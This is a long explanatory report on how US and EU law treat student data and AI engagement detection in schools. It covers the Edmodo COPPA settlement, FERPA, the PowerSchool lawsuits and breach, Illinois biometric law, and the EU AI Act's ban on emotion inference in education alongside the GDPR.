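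The bar refused the offer. According to Law360, Judge Beeler ruled that the remote accommodations would impose an "undue burden" on the bar, citing practical limits on what it could do in time for the October 2020 exam. The graduates asked an appeals court to step in, and Brown and colleagues described the case as still pending in 2022. The ruling concerned which exam arrangements the bar had to offer, not whether flagging a disability-related movement is discrimination. Students at two Illinois universities have instead sued over proctoring under a biometric privacy law.

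The undue burden argument may be weaker in later cases, because it depended partly on how little time the bar had. Other examiners also provided accommodations. Tara Roslin, who has Crohn's disease and another chronic condition, says that New York refused to accommodate her remotely. The District of Columbia arranged a different format for her and let her leave the screen to use the bathroom.

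## Who consents for a child in United States schools

American schools often consent to data collection on behalf of a child's parents. In May 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Edmodo, a platform teachers used to run online classes, of collecting children's data without valid consent. The case concerned the limits of schools' power to consent for parents. A company that scores children's attention would need consent under the same rules, although the case did not involve engagement detection.

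### What Edmodo collected

Students registered for Edmodo with a name and email address, and sometimes a phone number or date of birth, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023), filed on the FTC's behalf. They could add their school, location and a profile picture. The platform automatically recorded cookies, device details and IP addresses, which are numbers that identify an internet connection. Edmodo estimated that about 600,000 American children under 13 used it in 2020.

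From at least 2018 until September 2022, Edmodo used these identifiers to show advertisements on its free version, and let advertising partners collect IP addresses too. The complaint calls the advertisements "contextual", which normally means they are chosen to match the page rather than the person. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release, *Permanent Injunction Imposed On Online Education Platform Company Edmodo, LLC*, calls them "targeted". The complaint is probably more reliable.

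Edmodo had no policy for deleting data until March 2020, when it had about 36 million student accounts, only one million of them active. It then began deleting accounts after two years without use, but the government objected that the company had never shown why it needed to keep them that long.

### How the duty to ask parents fell to teachers

Any teacher could sign up for the free version without the school's approval. The sign-up page linked to the terms of service in small print. At the bottom of their second page, the terms made teachers and schools "solely responsible" for complying with the children's privacy law and required them to get written consent from every parent. The terms referred to links for a sample permission slip and further information, but neither link existed.

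Under the FTC's guidance, a school can consent for parents as their agent, or it can act as a go-between, passing the company's notice to parents and collecting their answers. The government argued that Edmodo could not rely on schools in either role. An agent has to know what it is agreeing to, and Edmodo never gave schools a proper notice. Schools can consent only to educational uses, which rules out advertising. Edmodo also did not explain the go-between role to schools or check whether any parent had consented. Some schools told parents that the platform had no advertisements.

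The Federal Trade Commission said the case was the first in which it had accused a company of unfairness for making schools comply with the law on the company's behalf.

### What the court ordered

Edmodo settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The terms appear in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023), and the court approved them:

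- Edmodo may not collect more data than a child needs to take part in an activity.
- It may not use schools as go-betweens. A school can still consent as the parents' agent, but only in a written agreement that describes the data and its uses, limits those uses to education and leaves the school in control of the data.
- It must destroy data for which it has no valid consent, along with any models or algorithms developed with such data.
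- It must delete children's data within a year of the end of a school's contract, unless the school asks for a different period.

The order also set a penalty of $6 million, or $10 for each child under 13 who used Edmodo in 2020. The court suspended the penalty because the company couldn't pay. Edmodo had already closed its American service in September 2022, so the order mattered mainly as a warning to others.

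The term about models would most alarm a company that sells engagement detection. If the company had trained its detector on children's webcam videos without consent, it would have to delete the detector as well as the videos.

The definition of an educational purpose is less strict. It covers any use related to a child's education and excludes commercial purposes unrelated to the service the school requested, such as advertising or building user profiles. A record of when a child gets bored is a profile, but if the school requested it, the company could call it part of the service. A school could probably consent to engagement detection under this definition.

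### COPPA and FERPA

The law in the Edmodo case was the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). It applies to companies that run commercial websites or online services aimed at children under 13, or that know they collect such children's data. These companies must tell parents what they collect and get "verifiable" consent, which means making a reasonable effort to check that the person agreeing is the parent. Parents can also see the data, have it deleted and stop further collection. COPPA doesn't bind schools or protect children once they turn 13.

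The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) applies to schools and colleges that receive money from the U.S. Department of Education. The Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* explains that schools keep records ranging from grades to discipline and mental health. FERPA lets parents inspect their child's education records and ask for corrections, and it generally bars schools from disclosing those records without their written consent. These rights pass to students when they turn 18 or enter college.

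The exception that matters most here lets schools share records with "school officials", who can be outside companies, without parents' consent. A company qualifies if it does work that the school would otherwise give to its own staff, has a legitimate educational interest in the records, and uses them only for that work under the school's direct control. Clarke (2026) criticises this arrangement, noting that FERPA has no clear cybersecurity requirements and that its last significant regulatory update was in 2011.

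Parents can't sue a school for violating FERPA, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that the law gives individuals no right to sue. Enforcement therefore depends on the Department of Education, whose strongest penalty is withholding funding.

### One engagement score under both laws

Suppose a nine-year-old at a public school uses reading software that monitors students through the webcam. The software gives the child an engagement score of 34 out of 100, and the software company stores it under the child's name.

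| Question | FERPA | COPPA |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover the score? | Yes, if the school or company keeps it | The video, yes; the score, less clearly |
| Who may see it without the parents' consent? | School staff with a legitimate reason, the company, and a new school if the child moves | Depends on what the parents or school agreed to |
| Can a parent inspect it? | Yes | Probably, but if the school consented, usually through the school |
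| Can a parent correct it? | They can ask, but may well fail | The law offers deletion instead |
| Can a parent refuse it? | No | Yes, unless the school consented for them |

FERPA defines an education record as one that relates directly to a student and that the school, or someone acting for it, maintains. A stored engagement score meets both conditions, but one that appears on the teacher's screen and then vanishes probably doesn't. In *Owasso Independent School District v. Falvo* (2002), the Supreme Court held that marks students put on each other's work weren't yet education records because the school wasn't keeping them. A school that deletes scores immediately therefore gives parents nothing to inspect, but deleting them still protects the child's privacy better than keeping them.

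The school has up to 45 days to show parents the record. It must also respond to reasonable requests to explain the record, which could be difficult because the teacher may not know how the software arrived at a score of 34.

Correcting the score would be harder. FERPA lets parents challenge information that is inaccurate, misleading or a violation of the child's privacy, and demand a hearing if the school refuses to change it. But the Department of Education has long said that this procedure is for facts recorded wrongly, not for grades or opinions that a parent disputes. If the parents said that their child was reading the whole time and that 34 was wrong, the school could reply that the software did produce a 34, so the record is accurate. Neither side could prove its case, because engagement has no true value to check against. If the parents lost, the 34 would stay in the record, but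 they could add a statement to it.

Under COPPA, a video of a child is personal information, so the company needs consent to record it and use it for scoring. It is less clear whether the score is also personal information. The law covers information about a child that a company collects from the child and combines with a name or other identifier, but the company calculates the score rather than collecting it. The FTC has said that inferences drawn from sources other than the child fall outside COPPA, but it didn't say this about inferences drawn from the child's own face. A parent who had the video deleted could not be sure that the company would also delete the score.

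A third federal law, the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA), might help in some cases. It requires parental consent before federally funded programs make students take part in surveys or evaluations that reveal certain sensitive matters, including psychological problems. A parent could make a better argument that the law covers software that regularly labels a child as upset than software that labels a child as bored, because boredom is not a psychological problem.

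### The 2025 changes to COPPA

The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) amended the regulations under COPPA and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Personal information now includes biometric identifiers that "can be used" to recognise someone automatically, such as facial templates, voiceprints and gait patterns. The FTC refused companies' request to cover only identifiers that they use for recognition, partly because companies might then collect sensitive data and keep it for later. An engagement detector that creates a facial template therefore needs consent even if it never identifies anyone.

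The FTC originally proposed to cover all "data derived from voice data, gait data, or facial data", which closely describes what a webcam engagement detector produces. Companies complained that this was too broad and could hold back educational products, and the FTC dropped the wording because some of this data can't identify anyone. A commenter also asked it to list brainwave patterns, heart rate patterns, typing patterns and mouse movements as examples, but the final rule names none of them. They may still count if they can identify a child, because the rule's list isn't exhaustive.

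Dropping the wording probably matters less than it seems. Companies already needed consent for video of a child. Measurements of a child's gaze also count as personal information if a company collects them online and stores them with the child's name or a device number, as most school software would.

The FTC also declined to make an exception for biometric data that companies delete promptly, so quick deletion doesn't remove the need for consent.

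The new retention rule (current text in eCFR's *Data retention and deletion requirements*) requires companies to publish a policy that states their purposes, their business need for keeping children's data and a time limit for deleting it. Companies can't keep the data indefinitely, but they can list several purposes, including improving their product. A company could therefore keep children's videos to improve its detector if it told parents, set a time limit and could show that it reasonably needed them.

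### What remains undecided

In 2024 the FTC proposed to write school consent into the COPPA rule. Its guidance already generally allowed the practice but had caused some confusion, partly because FERPA's guidelines sometimes conflicted with it, according to EdWeek Market Brief's *FTC’s Newly Proposed Privacy Rules Could Bring “Substantial Changes” to Ed-Tech Industry*. School consent under COPPA still rests on guidance because the FTC left the proposal out of the 2025 amendments to avoid a possible conflict with changes the Department of Education was planning to FERPA's regulations.

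The department scheduled its FERPA proposal for September 2026, according to Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026). The proposal was to cover the definition of education records and disclosures to vendors, the two points that determine how an engagement score is treated under FERPA. The law firm warned that such dates are often aspirational and thought the proposal might let parents sue over violations.

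The FTC has continued to act against education companies. In June 2026 it ordered Illuminate, a school software company, to improve its security and limit how long it keeps data. GovTech's *FTC Orders Illuminate to Improve Security, Limit Data Retention* (2026) reports that an earlier breach involved the data of 10.1 million students.

*Trump Admin. Turns to Student Privacy Laws in Gender Identity Fights* (Walsh, 2026) reported that the federal government was also increasingly citing student privacy laws in disputes with school districts over gender identity. AASA's *New DOJ Opinion Signals Stepped-Up FERPA and PPRA Enforcement* explains that a later Justice Department opinion covers parents' access to records under FERPA and their consent to surveys and evaluations under the PPRA. Stricter enforcement of access rights could help parents see an engagement score, but it wouldn't stop a company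 from calculating one.

### Parents against PowerSchool

PowerSchool sells software that many American schools use to keep grades, attendance and other student records. Emily Cherkin, David Concepción and their children sued the company in federal court in California, objecting that it collected and profited from schoolchildren's data without their parents' consent.

Captain Compliance's *The PowerSchool Privacy Lawsuit* reports that Judge James Donato gave a split ruling on 17 March 2025. Donato dismissed the claims of deceit, unfair competition and larceny, but let the parents amend them. He allowed the privacy and unjust enrichment claims to go ahead, according to ParentMap, a magazine for parents. Donato wrote that the complaint described a company collecting data "for its own commercial benefit" from information that children share as part of "legally required education". He thought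 that doing so without parental notice or consent could plausibly be "highly offensive to a reasonable person".

The ruling is encouraging for parents, but at that stage the judge had to assume their allegations were true. The ruling did not establish what PowerSchool had done, or that a school can never consent for a family. It does suggest that compulsory schooling strengthens the parents' case, since a child can't avoid the software by staying at home.

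But on 17 February 2026, another federal judge in California, Fred Slaughter, dismissed a similar suit against Renaissance Learning, which also makes school software. Bloomberg Government's *Renaissance Learning Beats Suit Over Collection of Student Data* (2026) reports that the parents had failed to plead their claims adequately, including those for invasion of privacy, wiretapping and unjust enrichment. The two cases don't directly contradict each other, because they involve different products and complaints, but they show that parents can't count on a court to let such a suit go past the pleading stage.

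PowerSchool has also agreed to pay $17.25 million to settle a suit about Naviance, a platform for planning college and careers. The suit alleged that students' communications were intercepted, and the court has not decided who is right, according to the official site, PowerSchool Naviance Settlement. GovTech reports that Chicago's public schools required students to use Naviance, so they couldn't opt out of its data collection. The settlement covers more than 10 million people, which is less than $1.73 each before legal fees.

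In a similar dispute in Washington State, four students at public schools in Spokane accuse Microsoft of profiting from their data, according to Law360's *Microsoft Harvests K-12 Student Data, Class Action Claims*. Microsoft has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that federal law overrides some of the claims and that the students had no reasonable expectation of privacy, Law360's *Microsoft Says Students' Data-Mining Allegations Fall Short* reports. If the court accepted the privacy argument broadly, a company could also use it to defend engagement scores.

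### The PowerSchool breach

In January 2025 PowerSchool disclosed that an intruder had used a stolen login for a customer support site to copy school records. The records included names and contact details and, for some people, Social Security numbers and medical information. Bloomberg Government's *Bain Struggles to Dismiss PowerSchool User Data Breach Claims* (2026) puts the number of people affected at about 50 million. Lawyers for the victims, in Labaton Keller Sucharow's *In re PowerSchool Holdings, Inc. and PowerSchool Group, LLC*, say it was over 60 million.

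PowerSchool paid a ransom, hoping the data would be deleted. In May 2025 it acknowledged that someone was using the stolen data to threaten school districts. Families, districts and the state of Texas have sued. On 18 March 2026 a federal judge in California largely refused to dismiss claims against PowerSchool and its owner, the investment firm Bain Capital.

Central storage can expose fewer students on average than local storage. Suppose 1,000 districts each hold the records of 5,000 students and each has a 2% chance of a breach in any year. On average, breaches expose the records of 100,000 students a year. If one company with better security holds all five million students' records and has a 1% chance of a breach, the average falls to 50,000. But a breach at that company would expose all five million students at once, and such a large collection is also more attractive to thieves.

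A company can't prevent every theft, but it can store less data. If PowerSchool had stored daily engagement scores with these records, the intruder could have copied those too. Students can't replace a record of their boredom at age nine the way they can replace a stolen password.

### What the states add

Illinois has the best-known state law on biometric data, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. The Act requires private organisations to get a written release before they collect certain identifiers, including scans of face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, so the Act is a far greater legal threat to companies than FERPA is to schools.

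Students who sued over remote proctoring had mixed results. Federal judges dismissed cases against Northwestern and DePaul in 2022. The Illinois law exempts financial institutions that are subject to a federal financial privacy law, and the judges accepted that universities handling student loans qualify. The exemption did not protect Respondus, which makes proctoring software, and a federal judge let some claims against it go ahead the same year. A student who objects to a university's proctoring may therefore have a better case against the software company than against the university.

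The law might not cover engagement detection. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that a numerical description of a face isn't covered if it can't identify anyone. Measurements of gaze and eyebrow movements may well fall outside the law for the same reason. The law also exempts government agencies and some of their contractors, which could protect companies that work for public schools.

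A separate section of the Illinois School Code may be more useful. School districts need a parent's written permission to collect biometric information from students, and they can't deny a student services because the parent refused. They may use the information only for identification or fraud prevention, so a district that used face recognition to take attendance couldn't reuse that data to measure engagement. But this section covers only information collected through an identification process, so it probably wouldn't apply to a camera that scores faces without recognising them.

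New York went further in September 2023, when its education commissioner banned schools from buying or using face recognition after a dispute over a security system in the Lockport school district. Schools can still decide whether to use other biometric identifying technology, after considering its effectiveness, its effect on privacy and civil rights, and parents' views. The ban covers tools that identify people, so it would stop software that recognises a student and then estimates the student's mood, but not software that only estimates moods.

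New Mexico officials proposed a student data privacy rule in 2026. Willis (2026), in *New Mexico student privacy proposal would allow some AI training*, reports that the rule would not apply retroactively to existing vendor contracts. A school that had already bought engagement detection could therefore keep using it under the old terms.

### Testing the case for school consent

Schools and vendors have a strong practical argument against requiring a consent form from every family. If each family in a class of 30 has a 95% chance of returning a form, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. In nearly four classes out of five, the teacher would have to drop the software or prepare a separate lesson for at least one child, often because a form was lost and not because anyone objected. A teacher who used ten programs a year would have to collect 300 forms.

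School officials also argued about who should sign contracts with companies. The Edmodo order defined a school as an individual day or residential school, which appeared to leave out districts. *A Wild 48 Hours for Federal Student Privacy*, from the superintendents' association AASA, warned that companies might have to contract with every school separately. AASA and its allies wrote to the FTC that single schools lack districts' experience and resources for negotiating. They also objected on behalf of vendors, who would face many more contracts. The United States has roughly 13,000 school districts and nearly 100,000 public schools, so the number of contracts could have risen about sevenfold. AASA was later satisfied that the order would not change how districts work, as the title of its *FTC Decision in EdModo Case Won’t Impact District Operations* indicates.

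A school district with a lawyer is more likely to notice a bad clause than a teacher signing up between lessons or a parent with many privacy policies to read. But expertise helps only if the company is honest about what it does. Schools that used Edmodo didn't know enough to tell parents about the advertisements, and the Austrian education ministry couldn't explain what Microsoft's cookies were for.

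The practical argument is also much weaker for engagement detection than for ordinary software, if the company lets the school turn off scoring for individual students. A lost form then does no harm, because the child still does the same exercises as everyone else, just without a score.

A school may also want the scores for its own purposes, such as comparing teachers, impressing parents or justifying what it spent on the software. It doesn't know which child has an undisclosed condition or would be frightened by a camera, while the parents may. The best arrangement is probably for the district to vet the product and consent to the data collection the lessons need, and for parents to decide separately about engagement detection, which would stay off unless they agree. COPPA allows this, but neither COPPA nor FERPA clearly requires it.

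## The European Union's ban on emotion inference in education

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. Consent does not lift the ban, so a school could not legally install a camera that labels children as bored even if every parent in the class signed a form. In the United States, by contrast, schools can often consent to data collection in place of a child's parents.

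The main guide to the ban is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Commission, the EU's executive body, published the text on 4 February 2025 but postponed formal adoption until it had translations, as heise online's *AI Act in practice* explained. It adopted the guidelines in July 2025, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, dates the version in all official languages, which is now in force, to 29 July. The examples below come from the February text. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the ban.

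### The four conditions

The ban applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this specific purpose, or uses it.
2. The system infers the emotions of a person.
3. This happens in a workplace or an educational institution.
4. The system is not intended for medical or safety reasons.

The first condition covers both the company that sells the software and the school that runs it. The European Commission reads "educational institution" broadly, to cover public and private institutions, vocational schools, online courses, students of any age and people still applying for a place. The ban also protects teachers, because a school is their workplace.

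The second condition causes most of the arguments. The Commission interprets emotion broadly and treats the Act's list, which includes happiness, anger, shame and amusement, as examples. A company can't avoid the ban by calling anger "an angry attitude". But physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions. Noting a visible expression or gesture doesn't count as inferring an emotion either, so software may record that a student is smiling but not conclude that the student is happy.

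The Commission also limits the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, although Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention such data. It takes the limit from the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system", so that the ban and the Act's other rules on emotion recognition cover the same kind of software.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of global annual revenue, according to uinat.pages.dev's *EU AI Act enforcement begins 2026*. The higher amount applies to large companies and the lower to small ones. A company with €1 billion in revenue could be fined up to €70 million, and a start-up with €2 million up to €140,000. Each country decides how far its public bodies can be fined, so a public school may face a much smaller fine than its supplier.

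### Why lawmakers chose a ban

The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the ban. The first is that the science behind emotion recognition is weak. The preamble lists "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" as shortcomings, and these closely match three of the four tests that Barrett and colleagues applied to facial expressions. The second is that students and workers have less power than the institutions that would be reading their emotions.

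The main reason for the ban matters because the science of emotion inference could improve. In *Teaching without emotions*, Kupiec reports that some commentators fear a loophole, since better software might remove the justification for the ban. Kupiec disagrees, arguing that the main reason is the unequal power between schools and students, and that even perfectly accurate software would let schools watch students in a way the students could hardly contest.

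The scope of the ban supports Kupiec. Shops may use emotion recognition on customers, subject to other rules, although a customer's face is no easier to read than a student's. If lawmakers had worried only about accuracy, they would have had no reason to treat the two differently. EPIC (2024), an American privacy organisation, called for a ban on emotion recognition everywhere in its comments to the Dutch data protection authority.

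EPIC describes a Paris business school that in 2017 used eye tracking and facial expressions to estimate whether students in online classes were paying attention. When the software classified a student as inattentive, it notified the student and the professor. A school that did this today would probably be breaking EU law.

### The Commission's examples

The European Commission gives examples from education, and small changes in how a school uses the software can change the answer:

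| What the institution does | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Uses emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention | Yes |
| Tracks where students look during an online exam | No, unless the software also detects emotions such as anxiety |
| Detects students talking to each other during online lectures | No, unless the software also detects emotions such as interest |
| Requires students to use a language app that recognises emotions | Yes |
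| Uses emotion recognition in admission tests | Yes |
| Uses emotion recognition in role-play to train actors or teachers | No, if the results can't affect grades or certificates |
| Uses emotion recognition to assess well-being, motivation or satisfaction with learning | Yes |

Whether the ban applies to the language app depends on who decides to use it. A teenager who downloads it at home may let it read their face, but the ban applies if a teacher sets it as homework. This distinction fits the worry about unequal power, since the teenager can delete the app but can't easily refuse the homework. It also leaves students free to use attention tools they choose themselves.

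The Commission also interprets biometric data broadly, to include faces, voices, posture, the way a person walks, eye movements, heartbeats, brain activity recorded by EEG, and typing rhythm. It excludes what a person writes, such as messages to an AI tutor.

### A head count, a gaze score and a boredom label

Three of the measures described earlier show where the ban is clear and where it isn't. Suppose that a European school uses each of them during ordinary lessons:

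| Question | Head-up rate | Attention score from gaze | Boredom label from clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it use biometric data? | Probably, because it measures posture | Yes | Probably not |
| Does it infer an emotion? | No, if it only counts heads | Disputed | Yes |
| Does the ban apply? | Probably not | Uncertain, but likely if the score is meant to show interest | Probably not |

Software that only counts raised heads does not infer emotion, because a raised head is a visible gesture. A lecturer may conclude from a low head-up rate that the class is bored, but the lecturer, not an AI system, has made that inference.

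Software that reports that 60% of a class looks bored would probably break the ban if it calculates that figure face by face, even if the teacher sees only the percentage. The European Commission accepts that a system can measure the general noise and mood of a crowd without inferring any particular person's emotions, but it says that a system that checks whether there are many angry faces does infer the emotions of individuals. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) likewise treat concert cameras as emotion recognition if they screen individuals to judge the mood of the audience.

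The attention score is the hardest of the three to classify, because the Commission never directly says whether attention is an emotion. Its example of a banned system is "an emotion recognition AI system" that infers interest and attention. This could mean that attention counts as an emotion, or only that schools may not use software that already recognises emotions to estimate attention as well.

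A company selling attention scores could reasonably argue that the ban does not cover them because attention is not an emotion. Researchers usually class attention as cognitive engagement, separate from emotional engagement, and every example of an emotion in the Act's preamble is a feeling. The Commission also says in the 2026 draft that detecting when a driver "loses focus" is not emotion recognition.

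The case against the company is stronger. The driver example concerns drowsiness, falling asleep and sudden health problems, which are physical states, and sudden health problems rarely explain why a student stops listening. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban list monitoring learners' attention or engagement as a use of emotion recognition. The guidelines also bar employers from measuring boredom unless a lack of concentration would be dangerous, for example around machinery. That exception would hardly be necessary if measuring concentration were always legal. The 2026 draft also lists "bored" and "curious" as emotions, which makes it difficult to market a score that separates bored students from curious ones as something other than emotion inference.

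Whether the ban applies may depend on what the software reports. A report that a student looked at the screen for 70% of the lesson describes eye movements and is probably legal, while a report that the student was interested for that long is probably illegal. A report that the student was attentive falls between the two, and a school that buys such a score takes a legal risk. Attention scores like those from the EEG headbands in Jinhua carry the same risk, since the Commission counts EEG as biometric data.

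The boredom label, by contrast, clearly names an emotion, but a detector like the one for ASSISTments infers it from hint requests, wrong answers and response times. The number of hints a student asks for is not a physical or behavioural trait in the sense the Commission describes. Response times are less clear, because they partly reflect how a person moves and reacts, and a detector that added typing rhythm or mouse movements would be much closer to falling under the ban. A court could also reject the Commission's view that the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, since the article itself bans inferring emotions without mentioning such data. The boredom label would then be illegal whatever data the software used.

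The ban probably allows a school to label a student "bored" from clicks but not from a face. Click-based software doesn't film anyone, but the teacher sees the same label, the student has no more power to object, and the click-based boredom detector was only somewhat better than guessing. If unequal power is the main reason for the ban, it is hard to justify treating the two methods differently.

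### Intentions and side functions

The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers inferring "emotions or intentions", but the ban mentions only emotions. The Commission still reads the ban as including intentions, and the Dutch data protection authority agrees. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, says in its analysis *Red Lines under EU AI Act* that the ban seems to leave intentions out. It also objects that the Commission never explains what an intention is. One of the Commission's examples, software that infers that a student "is furious and about to become violent", mixes an emotion with a prediction.

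The think tank has the better argument from the wording, since lawmakers who wrote "emotions or intentions" in one article and "emotions" in another may well have meant the difference. Kupiec wrongly writes that the ban explicitly names intentions. The Commission's reading protects students better, though. Without it, a school could use cameras to predict which students intend to drop out, as long as the software did not infer their emotions.

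The disagreement matters most for exams. Kupiec would apply the ban to software that reports a "likely intent to glance off-screen". But the European Commission's 2026 draft lists software that analyses behaviour for signs of cheating as high-risk, which means it is legal if it meets certain requirements. So the Commission apparently doesn't think that looking for signs of cheating counts as inferring an intention, or it hasn't noticed the conflict.

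It is also disputed whether the ban covers software with a different main purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether a system that monitors students during a test and also identifies emotions would be banned. The Commission's exam example suggests that it would be, because eye tracking becomes illegal once the software "is also used to detect emotions". But the Commission also says that security cameras at a football stadium may unavoidably read the emotions of staff as well, which the ban does not cover because the staff are not the target.

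These positions are compatible because the stadium's cameras are meant for the crowd and capture staff only incidentally, while an exam monitoring system is meant to watch students. Using that system to infer students' emotions therefore breaks the ban, even if the school's main aim is to detect cheating.

Schools may also buy functions that they don't turn on, like those that worried students in Nanjing. A school that never runs an emotion detector isn't using it. But the Commission notes that the test for placing a product on the market is whether the technology can infer emotions. A company could therefore break the law by selling schools a product with an emotion detector, even if no school ever turned it on.

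Teachers can also break the ban without buying a specialized product. A teacher who uploads a class photo to a general AI model and asks who looks bored is probably using an AI system to infer students' emotions.

### Two definitions of biometric data

Under the AI Act, biometric data is personal data that results from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The GDPR's definition adds that the data must allow or confirm the person's unique identification.

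This extra requirement affects which engagement-detection data counts as biometric. A face template that recognises a student is biometric data under both the AI Act and the GDPR. Measurements of how far a student's eyebrows are raised may not identify anyone, so they would be biometric data only under the AI Act. The GDPR would still protect them as personal data if the school could link them to a student, but its stricter rules for sensitive data would not apply.

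The AI Act and the GDPR define biometric data differently, and the European Commission says in a footnote that each definition applies under its own law. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that, according to the AI Act's preamble, the Act's concept of biometric data should be interpreted "in the light of" the GDPR's. If the ban used the GDPR's definition, many emotion detectors would fall outside it because they can't identify anyone.

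The Commission's reading is more convincing. Lawmakers took most of the definition from the GDPR but left out the words about identification, probably deliberately. The other reading would also defeat the purpose of the ban. A teacher already knows who sits where, so a detector can expose a student's mood without recognising the student's face.

### Medical and safety exceptions

The European Commission reads both exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic use means using a medical device with a CE mark, which shows that the maker declares it meets EU requirements. General concern for students' health is not enough, so a school may not scan faces for signs of depression or burnout. It may use emotion recognition to assist students with autism, for example by helping them understand what classmates are feeling, or to make lessons more accessible to blind or deaf students.

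The boundary may cause problems for products that promise to help disabled students. The Commission's 2026 draft describes an AI "learning companion" that adjusts lessons to keep students with autism, dyslexia or ADHD engaged and motivated. The ban doesn't prevent this if the adjustments are based on students' answers. If a school requires students to use the product and it infers stress from their faces, it needs the medical exception, which doesn't cover improving motivation. BrainCo's headset for children with ADHD would need a CE mark for therapeutic use in a European school, regardless of its status in China.

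Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud doesn't count, and preventing cheating wouldn't either. By analogy with the Commission's examples about workers, a vocational school might monitor whether a student is losing concentration at a dangerous machine, but it couldn't use the results for grading.

Even then, the school must show that monitoring is strictly necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work. The Commission suggests getting a written expert opinion beforehand and limiting how long the monitoring lasts and how many people it covers. Software that listens for aggression would struggle to meet this standard because it can mistake harmless sounds for aggression. EPIC cites a 2019 test by the news organisation ProPublica in which cheering, loud laughter and coughing set off one such detector.

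### What the GDPR already did

European regulators restricted classroom cameras before the AI Act existed. In the 2019 Skellefteå case, the Swedish regulator found that students' consent to face recognition for attendance was invalid because the students depended on the school. The system used biometric data as the GDPR defines it because it identified students, and a school needs a specific exception to use such data. Without valid consent, no exception covered the municipality's use.

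The regulator also had objections that a better consent form would not have resolved. It found the cameras disproportionate because the school could take attendance in less intrusive ways. It also found that the municipality had neither properly assessed the risks to students nor consulted the regulator before the trial.

Consent in schools can be valid. Under the EDPB's guidance on consent, a public school can ask students whether it may print their photographs in a student magazine, if those who refuse lose nothing. A classroom-wide engagement detector is harder to refuse because, as EPIC points out, it monitors everyone in the room, including students who object.

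If its software doesn't identify anyone, the GDPR's stricter rules for biometric data don't apply, and a public school could argue that it needs the software to educate children instead of relying on consent. But it would have to show that the software is necessary. That is harder for an attention score than for attendance, because a teacher can find out whether a student is following the lesson by asking a question. Schools do have to know who is present, but the Swedish regulator thought that cameras went too far even for that purpose.

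The Skellefteå system would not break the AI Act's ban, because it recognised faces and did not infer emotions. The GDPR therefore still applies to some systems that the ban doesn't cover. A system that marks students present and then uses the same camera to estimate their mood would face problems under both laws.

The GDPR also applied to emotion recognition before the ban. In 2022, the Hungarian data protection authority ruled against Budapest Bank, which had used AI to infer the emotions of customers and employees from their voices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and stressed that employees were vulnerable as subordinates. It treated the voice data as ordinary personal data that carried a high risk, not as biometric data, and a regulator could treat students' gaze data the same way.

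Kupiec argues that emotion recognition also conflicts with the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, even where the medical or safety exception applies. Nobody can check whether a student felt bored, so a school can't show that the label is right. This objection is serious when the record labels the student "bored", but weaker when it lists only the software's estimate, such as a 60% chance of boredom, because that may be an accurate record of a poor estimate. The school would then have to explain why it was keeping a poor estimate, and the GDPR's fairness requirement might be more useful to the student than its accuracy requirement.

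### Rules for systems that stay legal

The AI Act classes some permitted systems as "high-risk". The company that provides such a system must assess and reduce its risks, use suitable training data, document how it works and make human oversight possible. Schools must follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system and tell students that it is being used on them. Public bodies must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before they start using it.

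The European Union classifies emotion recognition as high-risk when the ban doesn't cover it, for example under the medical exception. AI systems are also high-risk if they are used to decide on admissions, evaluate what students have learned, decide what level of education suits them, or detect cheating in tests.

Ordinary engagement tracking is not on that list. In its 2026 draft, the European Commission says platforms that "track student engagement and progress" to support teaching should not count as high-risk. It published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The draft doesn't make it legal to infer emotions from faces, because the ban applies whether or not a system counts as high-risk. But a system that infers boredom from clicks would probably not be subject to the ban or the high-risk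 duties.

The classification changes if engagement data affects grades. The draft gives the example of a learning assistant that writes reports on students' progress, which is high-risk because teachers use the reports when deciding final grades. A school that starts counting engagement scores towards grades could therefore make its software high-risk without changing the code.

Webcam monitoring like ViBe's would probably also fall outside both the ban and the rule on cheating. The software checks that the right face is in view during lessons but doesn't infer emotion, and the draft limits the rule on cheating to tests. A European student would have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

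Exam proctoring is high-risk, but the draft surprisingly exempts some AI systems used for it. For example, a human proctor who notices that a student keeps looking away from the screen could ask an exempt system whether this resembles known cheating. The Commission's reason is that the system only improves on something a person has already done. This gives little protection to a student whose disability affects their gaze, because the proctor may misread the movement and software trained on past cheating may then confirm the mistake. The exemption also seems to conflict with another part of the draft, which says that a system that profiles people can't be exempt. Analysing a student's keystrokes and mouse movements to judge whether they are cheating looks very much like profiling.

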